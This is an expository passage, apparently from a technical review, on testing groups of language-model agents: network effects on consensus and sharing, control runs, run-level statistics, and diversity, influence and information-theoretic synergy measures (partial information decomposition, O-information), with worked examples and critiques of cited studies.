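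The proportion of contacts who had shared was not enough to predict the decision. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, with a probability of at most 0.01. An agent that saw 20 of 100 contacts do so shared it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini therefore measured f(m, k), the chance of sharing when m of an agent's k contacts have shared. Since an agent decides again each time another contact shares, its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have is

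F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Three chances to share at 20 per cent each, for instance, add up to 49 per cent.

With these measurements, the researchers' calculations closely matched how posts spread among live agents, including how many initial sharers a post needed to sweep the network. When the researchers averaged over the number of contacts instead, their predictions of the final share of sharers were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points on the most uneven type of network. No general correction can fix this, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the post. The close match is less impressive because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so a measurement that included both numbers covered everything an agent could respond to. The measurement also took a lot of computation, at about two million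 queries per post.

Networks can also change the outcome when every agent has the same number of contacts. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the tables from the naming game to simulate agents on several kinds of network. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word usually won on every network. The two exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. For {she, he}, "she" won every run in groups of 10,000 where anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won 95 per cent of runs when each agent had four fixed partners. Llama groups that never agreed on {young, old} when anyone could meet anyone always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners.

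The agreement on {young, old} disappeared when the researchers reshuffled everyone's partners before each interaction, because it depended on neighbours coming to share a history. The mean-field equation leaves out that history by treating every partner as a random draw from the whole group. A simulation that uses the same table but includes the network gives the right answer, so the error lies in the equation rather than in predicting a group from its members. It is less certain whether live models would behave like the simulated ones. Passaro and colleagues knew of only one study of networked language models playing the naming game, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), and its groups had 16 agents.

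### Long memories, free conversation and mixed models

A complete table becomes impossible as agents remember more rounds or choose among more names. Doubling the memory to ten rounds raises the number of states from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. Keeping five rounds but allowing ten names, as Ashery and colleagues did in their main experiment, raises it to about 10 billion. The tester then has to sample histories or describe them by a few features, such as how often each name has matched. Leaving out a feature can cause the kind of error that Baumann and Starnini found when they ignored the number of contacts.

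Free conversation has no list of states. Flint and colleagues tried a version of the naming game in which agents also gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed biases that grew with group size, but the study did not establish whether reversals also survive. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) went further and let 32 agents with different personas argue over mathematics problems and political statements for eight rounds. They used a model much like De Marzo and colleagues' curve, with separate terms for friendly and unfriendly contacts, and it predicted how opinions would change on new questions and new types of network. But they fitted the model to opinion changes observed in groups, so it shows that conversation can be predictable but not that tests of one agent are enough to predict it.

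Groups that mix models raise a different problem, because an agent's response may depend on which model it hears from. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), by Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, one model classified a text, read a dissenting answer and explanation from another, and classified the text again. Gemma 27B was confident when working alone, giving the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95 per cent of the texts in a sarcasm test, yet it was the most easily swayed model, with an average influence score of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was more easily swayed by a copy of itself than by other models, while the reverse was true of Llama 70B.

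Testing each model with its own copies would therefore mispredict a mixed group. But the listener affected how far an answer moved more than the speaker did, so a tester who can't measure every pairing should at least measure every model as a listener, with several different speakers. Five models need 25 sets of measurements to cover every pairing, including each model with its own copies, and replacing one model requires nine new sets.

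## Setting up group runs and taking simple measurements

A tester who can't tabulate how an agent responds to every situation can instead run the group and measure what happens. Testers have to make several choices before the first run, because they can't use the log to answer questions they didn't plan for.

### Planning the runs

The tester first chooses the outcome of concern and defines it precisely enough that two people reading the same log would count it the same way. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring the time an error takes to reach half the agents and the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour. They report no experiments, but both outcomes are easy to measure. For example, the tester can give one of 20 agents a false price and note the round by which ten agents have repeated it. The results must include runs in which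 the error never spreads that far, because dropping them would make errors seem to spread faster than they do.

The tester then chooses the parts (usually the agents), the time step and the group signal, a single quantity that summarises all the agents at each time. A badly chosen signal can hide the behaviour. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of games in which each agent chooses A or B. They point out that the share of agents choosing A can stay constant while every agent alternates. If five of ten agents choose A and all ten switch every round, the share is always 50 per cent. They therefore measured switching:

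S = (number of times the agent changes its action) / (number of rounds − 1).

An agent that plays ABABABABAB scores 1, and one that plays AAAAABBBBB scores 1/9. The time step also matters, because a tester who recorded only every other round would see the alternating agent make the same choice every time.

The tester next chooses the group size, the connections between agents and the mix of models. Tests should cover several group sizes, because some of the naming-game reversals appeared only in groups of six or more. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends increasing the number of agents to look for tipping points, and rewording prompts to see whether the group's behaviour changes. It treats an agent with a new prompt or tool as a different agent, so the tested agents should match the deployed ones exactly.

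Reid and colleagues list four things to log: the state of the environment, each agent's actions, all messages with their times and recipients, and whatever the agents write in their memories, plans and reasoning. Testers should also save the model version, the settings and the full input behind every decision, because they need all three to replay a decision with one message changed.

### Control runs

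Suppose that groups of ten agents approve a faulty product in 40 per cent of runs. Four control runs help to explain why.

| Control run | Explanation that fails if the behaviour disappears |
|---|---|
| Each agent alone | Any one of these agents would do it anyway |
| The same agents, with as many turns but no contact | A shared model, a shared prompt or extra time to think is enough |
| One live agent with recorded partners | Reading such messages is enough, even if nobody responds to the agent |
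| A simple rule in place of each agent | The set-up produces this behaviour whatever the agents are |

The run without contact needs the most care. The tester should combine the agents' answers in the same way as the real group does, for example by majority vote, and check that the agents are actually isolated. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated were supposed to be isolated but were not.

Testers can use recorded partners, which send the agent messages but don't react to what it does. Lorè and colleagues replayed saved games and varied only the latest message, showing the agent its partner's real message, unrelated text, text attributed to the wrong player or no message at all. Testers can also invent the partners' answers. Reid and colleagues suggest asking factual questions alongside fabricated wrong answers from peers, then varying how many peers agree, to find the point at which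 an agent abandons a correct answer.

Working out what a simple rule would produce is sometimes enough to show that agents aren't following it. An agent that ignores the past and picks A with probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50 per cent. Without messages, agents running Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94.4 per cent of the time, so this rule can't explain their behaviour. Copying the partner's last action can't explain it either. Two copiers that start with the same action never switch, and two that start with different actions swap every round and never match. In one game, both Qwen agents alternated throughout in 591 of 600 pairs, and in about three-quarters of those pairs they chose the same action as each other every round.

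The rule "switch every round" reproduces this alternation without a partner, so a group-level explanation would be premature. However, when the agents could exchange one sentence before each round, average switching across the four models and four games fell from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent.

### Why the run is the unit

Agents in the same run affect one another, so their outcomes are not independent. Suppose there are 30 runs with ten agents each, every group ends in unanimous agreement, and half of the groups agree on A. Treating all 300 agents as independent would give the share choosing A a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The correct standard error is 9.1 points, because there are only 30 independent outcomes.

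Agreement is usually less than total. If the outcomes of any two agents in a run have correlation ρ, then n agents carry about as much evidence about the average as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8. Messages and rounds have the same problem. Lorè and colleagues had 344,898 chances to observe a switch, but these came from 19,161 pairs of agents. To calculate the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap: they drew whole pairs at random with replacement, recalculated the result, repeated this 10,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of the results.

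Counting runs rather than agents matters most when no run has failed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the rate of failed runs is about 1 per cent, even with ten agents in each run, because there were 300 runs and not 3,000.

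That limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulation and real use. An observed rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit. A safety factor of 3 would raise it from 1 to 3 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent before applying the factor would take 3,000 runs without a failure. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer to try to provoke them, for example by adding a malfunctioning agent. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen unprovoked.

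### Outcome rates and consensus share

The simplest measure is the outcome rate, the fraction of runs in which a chosen outcome occurs. The outcome can be anything the tester can count, such as a failed task or a price above some limit. The consensus share is the fraction of agents that hold the most common option at the end of a run, averaged over runs. If eight of ten agents end a run on option A, the fraction for that run is 0.8.

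Agents often agree by chance alone. If each agent tosses a fair coin, the average consensus share is 0.62 for ten agents and 0.75 for three, so small groups look more united than large ones even when nobody is communicating. The run without contact gives the right baseline for each group size. Even above that baseline, a high consensus share doesn't show whether the group agreed on a good answer or which agents persuaded the others.

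### Behavioural diversity

Diversity measures quantify how differently agents behave. Tucker Balch devised hierarchic social entropy (HSE) for robot teams in 2000, and Huot, Kaisers and Lapata adapted it to language models in *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026). They give every agent the same questions and record each agent's scores as a list. The distance between two agents is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. It is 0 if they succeed on the same questions and 1 if they have no successes in common.

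The next step is to sort the agents into clusters. An agent joins a cluster if it is within a distance h of any member. H(h) is the entropy of the clusters, calculated from the share of agents in each. A small h separates nearly all the agents and a large h merges them, so Balch's measure adds up the entropy over every value of h:

HSE = ∫ H(h) dh, from 0 to infinity.

Suppose three of four agents are identical and the fourth is at distance 1 from them. The entropy is 0.81 bits until h reaches 1 and zero after that, so HSE is 0.81. If the fourth agent is at distance 0.1, HSE is only 0.08. Without the sum over h, the entropy would be 0.81 in both cases.

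A later measure, designed for neural networks that control robots, takes a simple average. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, define SND as the mean distance over all pairs of agents:

SND = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs.

Their distance compares the probabilities that two networks assign to possible actions in the same situation. The measures can rank the same groups differently.

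| Four agents | HSE | SND |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
| Three identical, one at distance 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Two identical pairs at distance 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| All different, each 0.67 from the others | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| All different, each 1 from the others | 2.00 | 1.00 |

HSE grows with the number of distinct kinds of agent, while SND measures the typical difference between two agents. When Bettini and colleagues trained simulated robots with a separate goal each, increasing the team from two to eight raised HSE from 1.51 to 5.21 but left SND between about 1.4 and 1.5. When eight robots shared two goals, many pairs behaved almost identically, so SND was only 0.81, compared with 1.49 for two robots with one goal each. HSE is therefore better for finding out how many approaches a group has, and SND is better for detecting redundancy.

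A diversity score can distinguish between teams with the same success rate. In one of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, two robots carried an unbalanced load through a gap. In some teams the robots shared one network, and in others each robot had its own. Both kinds of team learned to earn the maximum reward, but those with separate networks had much higher SND. They also kept more of their performance when the researchers added noise to what the robots observed. Diversity may not fully explain this, because the two kinds of team also differed in how they were trained.

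Huot and colleagues found that a pool of 112 language models contained less variety than its size suggests. When they picked models to maximise diversity, the gains levelled off after about nine. Their measure records only how well each agent scored, so two agents that give different wrong answers to the same question look identical. It also measures agents that answer separately. To learn whether interaction makes agents more alike, a tester has to repeat the measurement after they interact and compare the change with that in agents kept apart.

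### Disagreement between models

Collaborative Entropy, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, introduced, distinguishes models that are unsure from models that contradict each other. Each model answers the same question several times, and a program puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. Let pᵢ be the distribution of model i's answers over the K models' shared clusters, and p̄ the average distribution. With equal weights,

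CoE = (1/K) Σ H(pᵢ) + (1/K) Σ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

The first term is the models' average uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

With equal weights, the uncertainty and disagreement terms in CoE always add up to the entropy of the pooled answers, so the total is no more informative than that entropy. For example, if one model always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", their uncertainty is 0 bits and their disagreement is 1 bit. If both models instead answer "yes" half the time, their uncertainty is 1 bit and their disagreement is 0. CoE is 1 bit in both cases, so a tester should report the two terms separately.

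Sun and colleagues tested how well CoE separated correct answers from wrong ones on 200 trivia questions. With two models, its AUROC was 0.683, against 0.670 for average uncertainty alone, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions. With three models, it was 0.772, against 0.687 for average uncertainty and 0.716 for disagreement. But in a more practical test, where the system answered only the 80 per cent of questions with the lowest scores, CoE gave no better accuracy than average uncertainty with either two or three models. The models never saw one another's answers, so CoE describes a collection of models before they interact.

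### Measures of dialogue

Conversations offer plenty to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, combine three features of a dialogue into one score between 0 and 1:

CORE = (H / log K) × (1 − r)^α × (1 − s)^β.

H is the entropy of the utterances' distribution across clusters, and K is the maximum number of clusters. r is the share of short word sequences that occur more than once, and s is the average similarity between consecutive turns. The exponents come from the dialogues' word statistics. α describes how strongly common words dominate, and β describes how fast the vocabulary grows. If H / log K = 0.8, r = 0.3, s = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 0.6, the score is 0.8 × 0.49 × 0.66 = 0.26.

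Across 5,760 dialogues between pairs of small models, the average CORE score was 0.247 in neutral conversations, 0.163 in cooperative ones and 0.155 in competitive ones. In the neutral setting, an exchange of pleasantries about the week scored 0.002 and a conversation about making spicy tuna rolls scored 0.447, so the score does pick up empty repetition. It is less clear that incentives explain the differences between the averages, because the tasks also differed. The neutral pairs chatted freely, the cooperative pairs solved a puzzle and the competitive pairs negotiated. Negotiators have good reason to keep repeating words like "price" and "offer", and CORE doesn't distinguish this useful repetition from a conversation that is stuck.

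Larger groups raise the same difficulty. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models agreed on short labels for online comments over one to five rounds. They used three simple measures:

- Stability is the share of outputs that stay exactly the same from one round to the next.
- Self-consistency is the similarity between the words an agent uses in consecutive rounds.
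- Confidence is the number of certain expressions ("clearly") minus the number of hedges ("perhaps"), divided by the length of the text.

By this last measure, "This is clearly satire" scores 1/4 even if the agent is wrong or unsure. DeepSeek's model scored as the least confident, perhaps partly because the researchers had left its reasoning text in the output.

The labels grew more alike as the discussions went on. In one discussion, all five models replaced labels such as "Misguided Compassion" and "Criticizing Enabling Culture" with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The wording overlap rose by 0.61, but Parfenova and colleagues judged that the group had lost distinctions worth keeping. The result was better in another discussion, where the shared label kept the original meaning but the overlap rose by only 0.45. The convergence also doesn't show how much the models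 learned from each other, since every model saw the others' summaries and there is no comparison with models revising alone.

### Influence

Parfenova and colleagues also measured influence as the similarity between one model's label and another's label from the previous round. But the labels could be similar because both models read the same comment. A more direct method is to change one agent's message, hold everything else fixed and record what the others do.

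Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, run the receiving agent once with the original message and once with the message removed or its words shuffled. For each possible answer o, the effect of the message is

ΔF(o) = log P(o | original message) − log P(o | changed message).

If a message raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the effect is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A shift in probability often leaves the final answer unchanged. For the small model Qwen3-4B, 5.70 per cent of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.20 per cent turned a right answer into a wrong one. For Gemma-3-4B, messages lowered accuracy on average.

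What the comparison shows depends on what replaces the message. Removing the message also removes the sign that a partner exists, so any effect might come from having a partner rather than from what the message contains. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), which studies agents that exchange internal activations instead of text, compares the real message with one from another test question and one that the receiver generates itself. If the message from another question works just as well, the content specific to this question doesn't matter, and if the receiver's own message does, the second agent adds nothing. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) changes a fact that only the sender knows, and with it the correct answer, while keeping the receiver's own input the same. If the receiver's answer changes to match, the information must have come through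 the channel.

Agents that choose words at random can give different answers even when nothing has changed, so the tester needs reruns with the original message as a baseline. If an agent's answer differs in 30 per cent of comparisons when the tester swaps a message and in 20 per cent when the message stays the same, only the extra 10 percentage points are evidence of influence.

Rerunning one decision shows only the immediate effect. To find the effect on the group, the tester changes the message and lets the run continue. *MACIE* (2025) does something similar by overriding one agent's actions, letting the others respond and averaging the outcome over many repetitions. It predicts those responses with a learned model of the system, so errors in that model also distort the measured influence. With language-model agents, a tester can often rerun the real group instead.

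Intervening on one message can still miss influence. If two agents send the same fact to a third, removing either message alone may not change the third agent's decision, even though removing both would. Testing messages one at a time would then assign both senders zero influence.

Transfer entropy needs no intervention, only a log. It measures how much agent X's current action helps to predict agent Y's next action, once Y's current action is known:

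T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ).

If X tosses a fair coin each round and Y copies the result one round later, transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if both agents copy coin tosses from a shared file, with Y one round behind X, even though neither agent affects the other. Only changing X's action would tell the two cases apart.

Transfer entropy can also be zero when one agent does influence another. In the games of Lorè and colleagues, most Qwen agents without messages switched actions every round, so an agent's current action was enough to predict its next one. Knowing the partner's action could not improve that prediction, even if the agent would have reacted to a different partner. Transfer entropy is most useful when the tester has only old logs, or when there are too many links to test each one by intervention. With 50 agents, there are 2,450 possible directed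 links. The tester can use the logs to choose which links to test by intervention, and include a few with low transfer entropy to check for missed influence.

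## Measuring information that only the agents together carry

Transfer entropy measures one sender and one receiver at a time, so it can miss information that two senders carry only in combination. Suppose agents A and B each toss a fair coin every round, and agent C answers "yes" in the next round if the two tosses matched and "no" otherwise. Transfer entropy from A to C and from B to C is zero, although the two tosses together determine C's answer.

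### Splitting information between two agents

Partial information decomposition takes the information that several sources carry about a target and separates out the part that only the sources together carry, called synergy. In a group of agents, the sources might be the agents' actions and the target the outcome of the task. Williams and Beer introduced the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) to replace an older measure that combined synergy and redundancy, the information that sources duplicate, into one number that could be negative.

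With two sources, X₁ and X₂, the information about a target Y has four parts. Each source may give unique information, written U₁ and U₂, that the other lacks. Redundancy, R, is what either source gives by itself, and synergy, S, is what they give only together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

I(X₁;Y) = U₁ + R

I(X₂;Y) = U₂ + R

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

A log of the agents' behaviour supplies the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. The analyst therefore has to add a definition of one part, usually redundancy. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts:

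R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

Putting this into the equations gives

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)},

so synergy under MMI is how much more the two sources give together than the better one gives alone.

Suppose two agents review a payment, and each approves or rejects it with equal probability. In the first case below, both agents relay the same verdict, which decides whether the payment goes through. In the other two, they vote independently. In the exclusive-or case, the payment goes to a human if the votes differ, and the target is whether that happens. In the AND case, the payment goes through only if both agents approve.

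| Case | Each agent alone | Both agents | Redundancy | Unique (each) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the AND case, the payment goes through one time in four, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and knowing both votes removes all of it. If the first agent rejects, the payment certainly fails. If it approves, which happens half the time, the outcome depends on the other agent's vote, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, so one vote gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

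The two votes have 0.311 bits of redundancy even though they are independent. Riedl and Rosas explain that redundancy can come from the way an outcome depends on its sources as well as from correlation between them. Here, seeing either agent reject the payment is enough to know that it will fail.

In the exclusive-or case, a tester who checked only the correlation between each vote and the outcome would conclude that the votes don't matter. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) uses the same rule as its example of dependence that pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

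### Pairs of agents over time

To apply the method to a group that acts over many rounds, the analyst uses something that happens later as the target. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) decomposed the information that the current states of two parts of a system give about their joint future. Riedl applied the same idea to pairs of agents, with the states of agents i and j at time t as the sources and both of their states ℓ steps later as the target. The synergistic part of this information is called pairwise dynamical synergy. Riedl calculated it for every pair and took the median as the group's score, so the score for a group of ten agents is the median of 45 values. The score doesn't require a group signal.

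Two agents that share no information and never interact can still get a high score. Suppose each agent chooses between two options and repeats its last choice nine times in ten. An agent's current choice gives 0.53 bits about its own next choice and nothing about the other's, so the two agents together give 1.06 bits about their joint future. MMI divides this into 0.53 bits of redundancy and 0.53 bits of synergy.

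*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) works through the version without noise, in which the target is a copy of two independent bits. MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, as does Williams and Beer's original definition. The paper also cites Varley's finding that MMI synergy can increase when a system is broken into separate parts, provided each part still depends on its own past.

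A raw pairwise score is therefore weak evidence of interaction. One remedy Riedl uses is to compare it with scores from data in which each agent's record has been shifted in time relative to the others. The two independent agents would still score about 0.53 bits in the shifted data, which would show that their score does not come from interaction.

More synergy also doesn't always mean stronger interaction. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) examined simulated random walkers whose movements were linked. As the researchers strengthened the link, synergy and redundancy both fell. When they perturbed the walkers instead of only observing them, a normalised synergy score rose as the link strengthened. This is another reason to intervene on a group where possible.

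### The group signal minus its parts

A second score, the practical criterion, uses a group signal V. It takes the information that the signal gives about its own future and subtracts what each agent gives about that future:

Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊ℓ) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊ℓ), summed over all agents k.

In the parity example from *Reconciling emergences*, the signal carries 0.53 bits of information about its own future and the individual parts carry none, so the score is 0.53.

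A positive score has an advantage over pairwise synergy because it implies some synergy under any definition that keeps all the parts non-negative. The signal is calculated from the agents' states, so all the agents together must give at least as much information as the signal does. If the signal gives more than the sum of what the agents give separately, some of that information must come only from agents in combination.

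A negative score is much harder to interpret. Suppose ten identical agents all switch between two options every round, and the group signal is the option they currently share. The signal gives 1 bit of information about its own future, and each agent's current option gives the same bit. The score is 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts that bit ten times.

This can hide real synergy. Suppose each agent also holds a private 0 or 1, and the group signal includes the parity of these bits, which carries over to the next round. No agent alone carries any information about the parity, so the group has 1 bit of synergy. The signal gives 2 bits of information about its future and each of the ten agents still gives 1, so the score is 2 − 10 = −8. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) describes the same flaw in an earlier whole-minus-parts measure, which turns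 negative when two parts are perfectly correlated. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive and point to a version that corrects for redundancy.

Positive scores can also mislead, because synergy doesn't require interaction. Suppose ten agents each produce a number every round, and each number has a correlation of 0.9 with the same agent's previous number. No agent affects another, and the group signal is the total. For normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). The total has a correlation of 0.9 with the next total, so it gives 1.20 bits of information about it. Each agent's number has a correlation of only 0.9/√10, or 0.28, with the next total, and gives 0.061 bits. The ten agents' values sum to 0.61 bits, so the score is 1.20 − 0.61 = +0.59 bits.

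The score is positive because the total depends on all ten numbers, and knowing one number gives little information about the total when the other nine are unknown. Two independent votes also produce a positive score when the target is the number of approvals. By Van Santen and colleagues' figures for the sum of two fair bits, each vote alone gives 0.5 bits of information about that number, and both together give 1.5. The group signal in Riedl's guessing game is also a sum, so a positive score there needs to be compared with the score of agents that don't coordinate.

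### O-information

Both scores so far depend on a target. O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed, describes the balance between redundancy and synergy among all the agents without one. For n agents it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(all agents) + Σ [H(agent j) − H(all agents except j)], summed over all agents j.

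A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For two agents it is always zero.

If three agents always make the same random choice between 0 and 1, every entropy in the formula is 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1. If instead two agents choose independently and the third chooses 1 only when their choices differ, the entropy is 1 bit for each agent, 2 bits for any pair and 2 bits for all three, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

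For larger groups, O-information leaves less to calculate and interpret than the practical criterion does. Ten agents that all copy the same random choice score +8, and ten agents whose choices are random except that their parity is always even score −8. Calculating it for ten agents takes only 21 entropies, though estimating their joint entropy can take a lot of data.

A score near zero is ambiguous, however. If three agents each hold one bit that they all share and a second bit that follows the exclusive-or rule, the two contributions cancel and Ω is 0, the same as for three independent agents. The integration T, the measure of total dependence introduced earlier, differs between these cases. It is 3 bits for the first group and 0 for the second. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend reporting a measure of total strength alongside O-information.

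The standard formula also compares the agents at a single moment. In the example with agents A, B and C, C's answer depends on tosses from the previous round, while A and B have already tossed again. The three current states are independent, so Ω is 0. *Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information* (2020) shows that the standard formula can fail this way when information flows over time, and proposes a version that includes a target's future state.

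### The case for tying emergence to synergy

Riedl and Rosas propose calling behaviour emergent only if it has synergy about task-relevant outcomes. They want a single standard because researchers use "synergy" for a team of agents outperforming its members, for interactions between components inside one model, and for the benefits of a person working with an AI system.

The restriction to relevant outcomes matters because almost any group has some joint property that nobody cares about. For example, ten agents' messages together determine whether their total word count is odd or even, and the messages of only nine may not reveal it. This would be synergy, but it would not help predict whether the group will finish its work.

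The proposal also distinguishes between explanations for a team's success that a success rate cannot separate. A team might do better than its members because one agent knows the answer (unique information), because several agents can check the same fact (redundancy), or because the answer follows only from combining what they know (synergy). If one agent fails, redundant information survives, but synergistic information may disappear completely.

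### When definitions of redundancy disagree

The distinction is only as clear as its definition of redundancy. Suppose a task has a two-bit answer and each of two agents knows a different bit. This is a simple division of labour, so each agent seems to have 1 bit of unique information. Suppose instead that both agents know the first bit, and the second is the exclusive-or of two private bits, one held by each agent. This looks like 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

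In both cases, each agent alone gives 1 bit about the answer and the two together give 2. As Van Santen and colleagues point out for a similar pair of examples, no definition that uses only these three quantities can distinguish the two cases. MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for both. A tester who used it would therefore call ordinary division of labour emergent, even though Riedl and Rosas associate division of labour with unique information.

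Other definitions use more of the data. One is BROJA, named after its authors' initials. It considers all systems in which each source has the same relationship to the target as in the real system, and takes the highest net redundancy among them. It gives no synergy for the divided task and 1 bit for the other. But on the AND case it gives the same synergy as MMI, while other definitions give less, so switching to BROJA does not resolve the disagreement.

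For two sources, Van Santen and colleagues show exactly how far non-negative definitions can differ. The three equations fix the difference between redundancy and synergy, so any definition that increases one must increase the other by the same amount. Synergy must lie between

max{0, I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)}

and the MMI value.

| Case | Lowest synergy | Highest synergy (MMI) |
|---|---|---|
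| Exclusive-or | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two votes, target is the number of approvals | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| AND | 0.19 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Two independent agents that usually repeat themselves | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Copied bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

This contradicts Riedl's claim that MMI makes synergy estimates more conservative. Riedl reasons that MMI tends to overestimate redundancy, but under the equations, overestimating redundancy raises the synergy estimate by the same amount. Van Santen and colleagues also simulated outcomes in which two sources each shifted the odds, with no interaction term. MMI gave a positive synergy estimate in 86 per cent of these systems. In 46 per cent, the estimate was positive even though the lowest possible synergy was zero.

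Riedl and Rosas accept that some desirable properties of a redundancy measure are incompatible, and that no definition is best for every purpose. They respond that many definitions agree in practice, and that researchers should choose one for stated reasons and check the result with another that could give a different result. Riedl's study used MMI to check results from Williams and Beer's definition, but these two agree in every example that Van Santen and colleagues tabulate, including those where other definitions differ. Reporting the lowest and highest values would be a better check for two sources and requires no extra data.

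Another reply is to find cases where the definition hardly matters. Riedl and Rosas discuss a study of people answering questions with help from an AI system. They look at questions that the AI could not solve alone. It has almost no information to contribute by itself on these questions, so its unique information and any redundancy must be close to zero under every definition. People still did better with the AI than without it, and the researchers found that a person's ability to work with the AI was distinct from their ability to work alone.

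A tester could do the same with agents by choosing problems that none of them solves alone, but an improvement would be hard to interpret. Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy even if the AI only reminds a person of something they already knew. By that standard, it would also count as synergy if an agent solved a problem after another agent said "try again", even though a control run with the same number of attempts might do just as well.

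### From two agents to ten

Adding agents increases the number of parts very quickly, because a full decomposition must consider every way in which groups of sources could overlap.

| Sources | Parts in the full decomposition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |

Riedl and Rosas agree that the full calculation is impractical with about six or more sources. They suggest calculating only the parts of interest, using a decomposition with fewer parts, combining results from small subsets of agents, or using a summary such as O-information.

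The shortcut of analysing only pairs cannot detect synergy that requires three or more agents. If an outcome depends on the parity of ten independent votes, no set of nine or fewer agents, including any of the 45 pairs, gives any information about it. Adding agents one at a time and keeping those that improve the prediction also fails here, because no agent improves it on its own.

Merging all the other agents into a single source creates a different problem. If the merged group gives at least as much information about the outcome as the remaining agent does, MMI assigns that agent no unique information, even if it knows something the others don't. Repeating the analysis for each agent would then suggest that no agent has unique information, purely because of how MMI is defined.

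A more basic objection to the full decomposition is that its parts are not a complete breakdown of the total information. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) constructs two systems whose parts are identical in the standard scheme but whose total information differs. This doesn't affect the calculations for two sources, but it means faster computers alone would not make the method work for large groups.

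### Choosing the parts, and whether simpler measures are enough

Even when analysts agree on a definition, their other choices can change the result. With the same two independent votes, MMI synergy is 1 bit if the target is whether the votes differ, 0.5 bits if it is whether both agents approve, and zero if it is the first agent's vote. The result can also depend on how analysts divide the system into parts and how much time they leave between the present and future states they compare.

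Riedl and Rosas reply that any claim of synergy holds only under the choices behind it, which researchers should justify and vary. Riedl, for example, tried the joint future of pairs, the group error and a statistical summary of all the guesses as targets. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes it less likely that decomposition can settle whether a group is emergent. Two teams could analyse the same log correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they were interested in different outcomes, though they would be able to see why they disagreed.

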